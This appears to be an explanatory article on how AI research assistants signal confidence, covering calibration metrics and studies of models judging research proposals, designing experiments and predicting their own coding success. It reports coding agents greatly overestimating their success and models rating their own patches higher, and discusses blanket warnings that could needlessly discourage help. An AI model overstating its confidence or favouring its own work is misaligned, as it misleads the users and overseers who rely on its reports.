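# How AI assistants should signal low confidence on judgment-heavy research tasks

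## What can an assistant be unsure about, and how is confidence measured?

AI research assistants are programs that run on large language models, which write text in reply to a request. Many can also search the literature, write code and run experiments. Some of this work is easy to check, since code can be tested, but advice seldom is. A doctoral student might ask, "Which of these two research proposals should I pursue?", and the assistant will name one and give reasons. The student still does not know how likely the recommendation is to be right, or whether it contains anything they would have missed after thinking alone for an hour.

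The mathematician Terence Tao told Matteo Wong in *The Atlantic* (24 February 2026, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist) that an AI tool usually gives no good indication of how confident it is, or else presents every answer as certain. Tao had no objection to tentative suggestions if they are flagged, but said that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately", which makes them less useful. Another mathematician, Martin Hairer, quoted the same month on the blog New Savanna (2026), added that it takes a lot of effort to find out whether such a confident answer holds up. Both were talking about mathematics, where a patient reader can eventually find out whether a proof is right, but the student with two proposals has no proof to check.

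### Tasks without an answer key

A judgment-heavy task is one whose result no program or answer key can check quickly, and on which experts often disagree. Choosing a research problem and deciding whether to believe a surprising result are judgment-heavy, while repairing a function until its tests pass and taking a multiple-choice exam are not. Skill at making such judgments is called research taste. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents, describes taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known, and as the step of the research workflow that people have not yet delegated.

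The word "quickly" matters in that definition because a proposal gets an answer of sorts if somebody spends a year on it. But the student will pursue only one of the two proposals and will never learn how the other would have gone.

Scoring an assistant on such a task therefore requires a substitute for the answer key, usually expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test around the student's question for AI safety. They had a model write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score again. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterward, and to 77% on the final set of 92 pairs, which excluded pairs of proposals with similar scores. Nobody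 ran the proposals, so a model that is "right" on this test has agreed with experienced researchers on the clearer cases, and a stated confidence of 70% can only mean a 70% chance of matching them.

Even that substitute is unreliable on close calls. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared proposals from a trained model with proposals derived from human work. They were unanimous on only 6.7% to 11.7% of the pairs, depending on the question. Three people choosing "win", "tie" or "loss" at random would be unanimous on about 11%.

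### Three different messages

An assistant that adds "I may be mistaken" to its advice could mean several things, and the student would act differently on each.

- "This answer is probably wrong" is a claim about the assistant: its chance of being right is below one half.
- "Nobody can know this yet" is a claim about the question.
- "You would do as well without me" is a claim about the assistant and this particular user. It means that the added value is about zero, where added value is how much better the user does with the assistant than without it, after the cost of checking its output.

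Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an experienced statistician asks whether a certain test suits a data set. The assistant is right on such questions 95% of the time, but the statistician would get the same ones right without help. The answer is probably correct and the matter is knowable, but the statistician has spent a few minutes reading and gained nothing.

Suppose a newcomer's training run keeps crashing. The assistant's first guess at the cause is right 40% of the time, the newcomer working alone would find the cause 10% of the time, and the suggested fix takes five minutes to try. The guess is probably wrong but still well worth having. The question is also within human knowledge, since an experienced engineer would know the cause.

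The remaining case is a long-shot proposal. An assistant can predict that such a proposal will fail and be right nine times in ten, simply because most long shots fail. Nobody can know whether a particular one will work until somebody tries it, but a student who didn't know how often such projects fail still learns something from the assistant's answer.

A medical study gives a real example of the gap between accuracy and added value. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group, who mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge,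 did better. In the transcripts, users often left out symptoms, and they often left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when a model had mentioned them, which may explain the result. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and the size of the gap may well have changed, but the 94.9% accuracy alone could not have shown how much the models would help users.

Different users can get very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 medical students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Added value can also disappear as the user learns. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) followed a pool of people who checked facts with and without AI help. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between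 two waves of the experiment, and by the later wave AI help no longer made them more accurate. One form of help, showing them the model's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a reason, based on a formal model. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the user already has. In the model, the user ignores this overlap and treats the AI's advice as entirely new evidence. If λ is below one half, the advice improves decisions however weak the AI is. If λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, because the user gains less from the new information than they lose by counting the shared information twice. For the statistician in the example above, λ is close to 1.

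An assistant could use "nobody can know this yet" as an excuse, so the claim needs evidence of another kind. Research on grant review provides some. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.75 counts as good. Stable habits of harsh or lenient reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Disagreement alone does not prove that a question is unanswerable, because one side may be right. But Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a literature review that found peer review to be at best a weak predictor of later research performance, and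 *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites work in which judgments of ideas often reversed after somebody carried the ideas out.

This distinction comes close to an older one in statistics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which more training data or a better search would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question and can't be reduced. If the student never said what "better" means, the uncertainty is aleatoric in this sense. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would have the model decline to answer, while *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) has it ask for clarification, which seems more useful when the student can still reply. The outcome of an experiment that nobody has run fits neither category well, because reading can't settle it today but a cheap pilot study might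 settle it next month. An assistant that tells the student "nobody can know this yet" should therefore mention the pilot study too.

### One hundred tasks, two assistants

Most research on confidence concerns the chance that an answer is wrong. It starts from stated confidence, the probability or wording a model uses to indicate how likely it is to be right. Models also assign internal probabilities to the words they produce, and these can differ from the stated confidence, but a user normally sees only the text. Every metric below requires a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and on judgment-heavy tasks the verdict is harder to obtain.

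Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 100 tasks, and a panel later judges the answers. Each assistant gets 30 right, so both have a base rate of 30%. Assistant A gives every answer a confidence of 30%. Assistant B gives 40 answers a confidence of 80%, and 24 of them are right. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 50%, and 6 of them are right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Assistant A is perfectly calibrated. Assistant B is overconfident throughout, since it is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence and 10% of those it gives with 50% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. It is zero for A and 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.32 for B.

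Yet A's confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help someone decide which answers to trust. A lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you win, with ties counting half. B's answers form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 of them, the two tie in 708, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 96. B's AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

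The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and B scores 0.262. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. On a task where that probability is 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.46 for stating 80%. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, which is what A does.

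So A beats B on both ECE and the Brier score. A researcher with time to follow up 40 of the 100 answers should still prefer B, because 24 of B's 40 most confident answers are right, while 40 of A's answers picked at random would include about 12 right ones.

If we change B's stated confidence from 80% to 60% and from 50% to 10%, its answers and their order stay the same, but its ECE drops to zero and its Brier score falls to 0.15, well below A's.

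| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B (80% or 50%) | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.262 | 0.112 | 0.06 |
| B relabelled (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |

The last two columns come from weather forecasting. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe how the Brier score splits into three parts. Reliability is the squared gap between stated and actual success rates in each group, averaged over all answers, and it raises the score. Resolution is the squared distance of each group's success rate from the base rate, averaged in the same way, and it lowers the score. The third part depends only on how varied the outcomes are, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in every row. Relabelling removed B's reliability penalty of 0.112 and did not change its resolution. A has no reliability penalty and no resolution,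 and relabelling cannot give it any resolution because all 100 answers would still share one number.

### What relabelling can repair

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2005), in *Comments on “Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification”*, wrote that past pairs of forecasts and outcomes can in principle be used to correct poor reliability, but that not much can be done about poor resolution. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found the same pattern in models that answer questions about medical images. They used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated to corrected confidence and keeps the order of the answers. Average ECE on closed-ended questions fell from 0.243 to 0.038, but AUROC did not change. To raise AUROC, they had to add new information, a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image, which improved it by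 about five percentage points on average. Poor discrimination can therefore be improved, but not by adjusting the confidence numbers alone.

One confidence signal can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several confidence signals for the same answers from a small model that was right 63% of the time. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state had a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better) and an AUROC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance). The average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer had a much worse Brier score, 0.36, but a better AUROC, 0.72. Stating 63% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the classifier's.

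Relabelling requires a record of settled outcomes, and a precise correction needs more than the 40 in the example, where 24 right answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Another thousand verdicts are easy to get for code, but each verdict on a research proposal takes an expert panel or a finished project. The correction may also stop being accurate when a new version of the model is released. Users are poorly placed to make the correction themselves because, as Jolliffe and Stephenson observed of weather forecasts, they tend to take the numbers at face value and rarely have the past data. The task therefore falls to developers, who publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

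Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful in deployment because it does not show whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on factual questions mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones, and even at an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%. Yona and colleagues' position seems stronger for judgment-heavy work, because nobody can add discrimination afterwards by adjusting the confidence scores. The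 scores still need to be calibrated before users see them as percentages.

Better discrimination can also make an assistant more useful at the same accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people took advice from simulated AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time. For each 0.1 increase in the adviser's AUROC, the accuracy of person and adviser together rose by about two percentage points relative to the better of the two alone. Such a gain can't be calculated from B's 100 answers alone, because it also depends on what people would have answered by themselves. If B's 24 confident successes are on tasks the student would have got right anyway, they don't improve the student's accuracy, whatever B's AUROC is.

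## On which research judgments do assistants still add little?

How much an assistant adds depends on how well people judge without it, and several measurements from 2026 compare assistants with people on research tasks. The results seem at first to conflict. Most models that choose between research proposals agree with experienced researchers about as often as random guessing would. But the best model at designing machine learning experiments needs less than half the computing time of the experts it competes with. And when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a model from April 2026 suggested a better next step almost two-thirds of the time.

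### Choosing between proposals

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues set out to measure the judgment the student makes when choosing between two proposals. Their proposals are plans of about 280 words for small experimental projects on AI safety that one or two researchers could finish in four months. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote all 135 of them, three for each of 45 short questions about open problems in the field.

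Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and stated their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss the proposals and score them again. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues made two proposals a test item if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer and checked it against the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. This gave 166 items, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped every proposal at ten appearances and kept 92. Agreement on those 92 was 77%, but this depends somewhat on which items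 the cap removes, since random removals gave 70% to 82%. On the 50 items where another researcher had scored both proposals, they reported 83% agreement.

Discussion did not make researchers agree more overall; agreement went from 53% to 49%. It rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and averaging two partners' first scores did not have the same effect. Stated confidence therefore predicted agreement much better after discussion. This may be partly because one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty. A short conversation can reveal such differences but will often not resolve them.

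The labels also lean on fewer people than the number ten suggests. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 right answers.

Accuracy among the nineteen models tested ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both did very well on general tests of AI agents at the time. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than both, at 56%.

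That ranking is weak evidence that some models are better than others. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so 95% of such scores fall between roughly 40% and 60%. The nineteen models average 52%, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is what nineteen independent random guessers would produce. The luckiest of those guessers could expect a score of about 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals.

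The evidence for a gap between models and researchers is stronger. Even the best model trails researchers by 17 points, about two and a half times the standard error of that gap. Fable 5 probably has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most frequent proposals.

The wording of the request also mattered. In the main test, models had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, which is closer to what a student would ask, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while several other models got worse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments. But models with such examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher tended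 to like, and these would not help much with a new researcher or field.

#### Was the comparison fair?

In an online comment, a reader raised a good objection to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers. The researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, but the models could not, and before they talked, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A co-author confirmed both facts but replied that a reasoning model can already use its thinking time to argue with itself, so varying that time is more principled than staging a discussion between models. The co-author granted, though, that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

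That qualification matters for a student working alone, whose first impression may be no better than Fable 5's answer. When researchers were strongly confident before any discussion and scored two proposals from different questions at least two points apart, others agreed with them 59% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%, because it compares one first impression with another, whereas the models were scored against labels already refined by discussion. A proper comparison would score researchers' first impressions against the final labels.

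If Fable 5's true accuracy on such pairs is 60%, "I am probably wrong" would be false, because the model is right more often than not. A newcomer who would otherwise guess gains ten percentage points in accuracy by following it. It would be true, and more useful, for the model to tell that newcomer, "You would do better to talk this over with an experienced colleague."

#### Where the models went wrong

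Some models gave different answers depending on which proposal came first. Swapping the order moved the stated probability by 25 points on average for Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, and by 4 points for Fable 5. Not all of Qwen's change was due to the order, since its probability also moved by 16 points when Baig and colleagues repeated the question without swapping the proposals. The student can check for this in a minute by asking once in each order. If the answer flips, it deserves no weight, but it can still be wrong if it doesn't.

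A subtler error is to give too much weight to how well a proposal fits its question, which the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. Eighteen pairs are very few (the standard error is about 12 points), but the models' written reasons also suggest this error. Fit to the question was the deciding factor in 42% of their reasons on these pairs and only 5% on pairs from different questions. On the latter, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time with the questions visible.

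Students normally describe what they want before asking which proposal is better, so the assistant may favour the proposal that echoes the request, even if the other is better.

The models also seem to have useful information that they fail to use. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' preferences mostly followed their ratings of importance, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23), and had little relation to their novelty ratings. So part of the shortfall may lie in how models weigh the information they have, and better training might fix that sooner than it would fix a lack of knowledge.

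Baig and colleagues cite earlier work that measured taste by citations rather than expert opinion. In a 2025 test, models read short descriptions of 38 papers on training language models to reason and predicted which had gathered citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. The researchers themselves called citation speed a flawed measure, so the result adds only a little to the evidence from experts.

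### Coming up with an approach

Students also ask assistants for research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. A language model then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. It compared them on type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The score is the share of the papers' content that at least one proposal anticipated, with more weight on rare matches.

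Even human papers score only 11% to 14% at anticipating one another on this measure, depending on the area. The models reached 18% of that human level on average. They matched the problems and motivations of upcoming human papers far more often than the concrete approaches and plans, which they rarely matched.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that resemble no human paper might be opportunities that people had missed. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest. Across all the AI proposals, the gap with the human papers was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. This is a problem for users because they notice the presentation first.

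In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which they considered the best of 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

The strongest assistants may do better than *IdeaTaste* suggests. The models it tested included Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, and light models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Researchers who published in the summer of 2026 could also read work from that spring, while the models had nothing later than 2025.

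### Designing experiments

The results are different once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems from AI development, including selecting training data for a language model and modelling human preferences. They keep the details secret so that the tasks cannot leak into training data.

The model under test acts as the researcher and never writes experiment code, so it can't make up for poorly chosen experiments by programming well. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip that AI developers use for training, or after 120 hours overall.

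Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, attempted the same tasks under the same limits. They had the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for models, which is therefore higher than a typical expert's performance.

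Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model and the expert by compute efficiency. They take the lower of the two runs' final scores and measure how long the other run took to reach it. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finished with that score after 40 hours and the expert passed it after 4, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. The overall figure is the geometric mean over runs and tasks.

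Claude Opus 5.5's average multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1's was 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beats the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because multipliers often differ by factors of ten or more between tasks, so a student with a ninth task can't rely on the average. Still, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a model that only equalled the experts would often be worth using.

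On these tasks, unlike in the choice between proposals, the model can see a score after every experiment, computed on validation data that resemble the final test data. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score and told the models only that a hidden one existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score in view. But one would expect a loss of about half if much of the advantage came from quick feedback.

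The same model, Opus 5, took both tests. It was about level with the best experts at designing experiments when it had a score to guide it. But when it had to predict which of two written proposals a researcher preferred, without being able to try anything out, it did no better than chance.

#### Reading the results

Even on TasteVal, people were still better at deciding what a result means. Repeating a training run with a different random seed changes the score a little, so a small improvement may be noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn base this on the transcripts they reviewed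 and give no score for it. This is still the study's most relevant finding for a student who asks whether a result can be trusted, and a model's high compute multiplier is not a reason to trust its judgment on that question.

Jaffe and Sherburn did measure a related skill, predicting results. They showed models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the score of the next one. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last. Models have closed about half of the gap between that guess's error and the lowest error possible given the random variation between repeated runs.

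On tasks of this size, originality did not separate the experts from the models. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final submissions by how far they departed from the published literature. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained none either: 72% combined known components, 20% followed known recipes and 8% modified a component.

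The runs also show that an assistant can be useful even when its next step will probably fail. In 57% of Fable 5.1's runs, nothing it tried after the first 30 hours of computing improved the result. An assistant at that point could truthfully warn that its next experiment will probably not help. But it would mislead the user if it added that they would do as well without it, given how it compares with experts over the whole run.

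### Suggesting the next step after a wrong turn

When a training run crashes or a model scores worse than expected, researchers have to decide where to look next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of such decisions, drawn from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude. The company picked 129 moments where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before eventually getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

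Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The standard error is a little over 4 points, so 64% is clearly above one half.

However, one half is an odd benchmark here because all the researchers' choices were already known to be poor, and Opus 4.5 still failed to improve on about half of them. Anthropic acknowledges that this selection rules out a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. It presents the moments as a fixed set of hard cases for comparing models over time, and the rise from 51% to 64% is informative for that purpose.

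The judge, itself a Claude model, might have preferred suggestions from other Claude models. To check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently does not favour Claude regardless of the facts, but a milder preference could still have inflated the 64% figure. The judge also had to infer the suggestions' results, because nobody carried them out.

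If a model's suggestion is better 64% of the time at wrong turns and 20% of the time elsewhere, wrong turns would have to make up more than about 68% of all moments for its suggestions to be better more often than not. Few researchers go wrong that often. But a researcher who has been stuck for two days has good reason to suspect a wrong turn and may need only a minute to reject a bad suggestion, so a second opinion is worth having. A researcher whose work is going well has less to gain and could lose time by following the advice.

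### Why a general warning about research would fail

The measurements differ in the judgment they cover, and also in what counts as being right and in who the human competitor is.

| Judgment | What decides who is right | Human comparison | Result for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two proposals is better | Opinion of experienced researchers | Other researchers, after discussion: 77% | 41% to 60% |
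| What to propose | Papers from the following year, plus expert review | The researchers in that field | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Which experiment to run next on a given problem | A measured score | The best of at least two experts | Up to 2.3 times as efficient |
| What to do next after a crash or a puzzling result | A Claude model with hindsight | A choice known to be poor | Up to 64% judged better |

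Only the second row covers finding a research problem, because the models in *IdeaTaste* chose their own problems within a field. Its score measures resemblance to later papers, which may not show whether a problem was worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn say that choosing problems is a part of taste they do not measure. None of these comparisons tested researchers with the assistant against researchers without it, as a productivity trial would. The results therefore show where a model could replace a person's judgment, but not how much it would add to that judgment.

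A useful warning about an assistant's research judgment has to depend on the kind of judgment. The evidence so far supports a warning when the assistant compares written proposals or decides whether a small improvement is real, but not when it plans experiments that return a score within hours. If a developer had the assistant attach "I add little to research judgments" to every research question, the warning could send a student away from the best help available for designing experiments with a clear score. If the developer removed the warning everywhere, a student choosing between two proposals would get a recommendation with no hint that the model may be close to guessing.

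Even a well-aimed warning would need regular revision. On the four TasteVal tasks with and without a score, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 under normal conditions, so the experts needed about a seventh of its computing time. A warning about experiment design would have been right when that model came out in November 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since then, and less than a year later Opus 5.5 was ahead of the experts. There is no such trend in choosing between proposals. Among the models that Baig and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 did slightly better than Opus 5 from July 2026. Neither set of scores includes the strongest models now in use.

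A company's overall verdict on a model is too coarse to replace such scores. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers in AI research and development. That is compatible with the TasteVal results, because a researcher's job includes choosing the problem and working without a score. But a student who asks which experiment to run next would learn very little from that verdict.

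## Can assistants tell when they are likely to fail?

A developer who knows how well a model does on a kind of task can attach the same warning to every task of that kind. A warning about the specific recommendation would be more useful to the student with two proposals, but the assistant would have to produce it itself. Coding agents, which edit and run software on their own, are the easiest assistants to test for this ability, because automated tests show afterwards whether their work succeeded.

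### Predicting success on code

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three leading models of the time attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code and its history but could not run anything, so it could not see the test results.

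The second copy gave estimates at three stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first copy had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a variant of the last stage, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
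|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
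| Brier score after a bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always stating the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models greatly overestimated how often they would succeed. On tasks they failed, 62% of the predictions gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while on tasks they succeeded at, only 11% gave a chance below 30%.

The last row of the table is calculated from the success rates alone, and it is better than every Brier score above it. Recalibrating against past results would fix this. The AUROC values are more worrying because recalibration would leave them between 0.51 and 0.64, which is too close to chance to help an engineer much in deciding which patches to trust.

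To test whether models favor their own work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches. Asking several models doesn't help much either. Before the work, all three models put their chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

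#### Why an early guess may be better than a late one

Predictions made before the work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than predictions made afterward, although the later reviewer had more information. None of the three differences is statistically significant. All three point the same way, but that would happen by chance one time in four if the models had worked on separate tasks. They all worked on the same 100 tasks, which makes chance agreement more likely.

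Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer. Language models are good at writing patches that look right, and a reviewer who sees one tends to judge whether it looks right instead of thinking about what makes the task hard, as a reviewer without a patch has to. On one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the reviewer first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

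If this explanation is right, a reviewer who distrusts the patch should recover some of the lost discrimination. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs did this for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT, which gives the explanation some support. The student can act on it simply by asking how likely the assistant is to choose well between two proposals *before* asking which one it prefers. Nobody has tested this on research judgments, though, and the discrimination to be recovered is weak, with an AUROC of only 0.64.

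#### Doubt that carries little information

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's drops were even slightly larger on the successes. Its average estimate of its chance of success went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, although its actual success rate was 27%. A developer who used these estimates to stop failing runs early would also have stopped runs that would have succeeded.

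Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same stretch. But its average estimate at the three-quarter point was 67%, about three times its success rate.

#### What the bug hunt changed

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence in all three models. On one task where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The extra checking raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

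Lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves its calibration, even if the model has become no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on each kind of patch when models were asked to look for bugs. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the bug hunt barely helped it tell them apart. Applying a standard correction to its ordinary estimates worked far better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The 0.01 is probably too low, because the success rate on a new set of 100 tasks would vary by about five points by chance alone, but the corrected estimates would still be much better calibrated than those from the bug hunt.

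For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches (18 and 16 points) than for good ones (5 and 8). The difference seems to reflect the quality of the patches, but there were so few successes that neither result is statistically significant.

A general shift toward pessimism also has a drawback that could not show up on these tasks, because the models failed most of them. On routine work where an assistant succeeds nine times in ten, the same instruction could make it claim low confidence on tasks where it would help.

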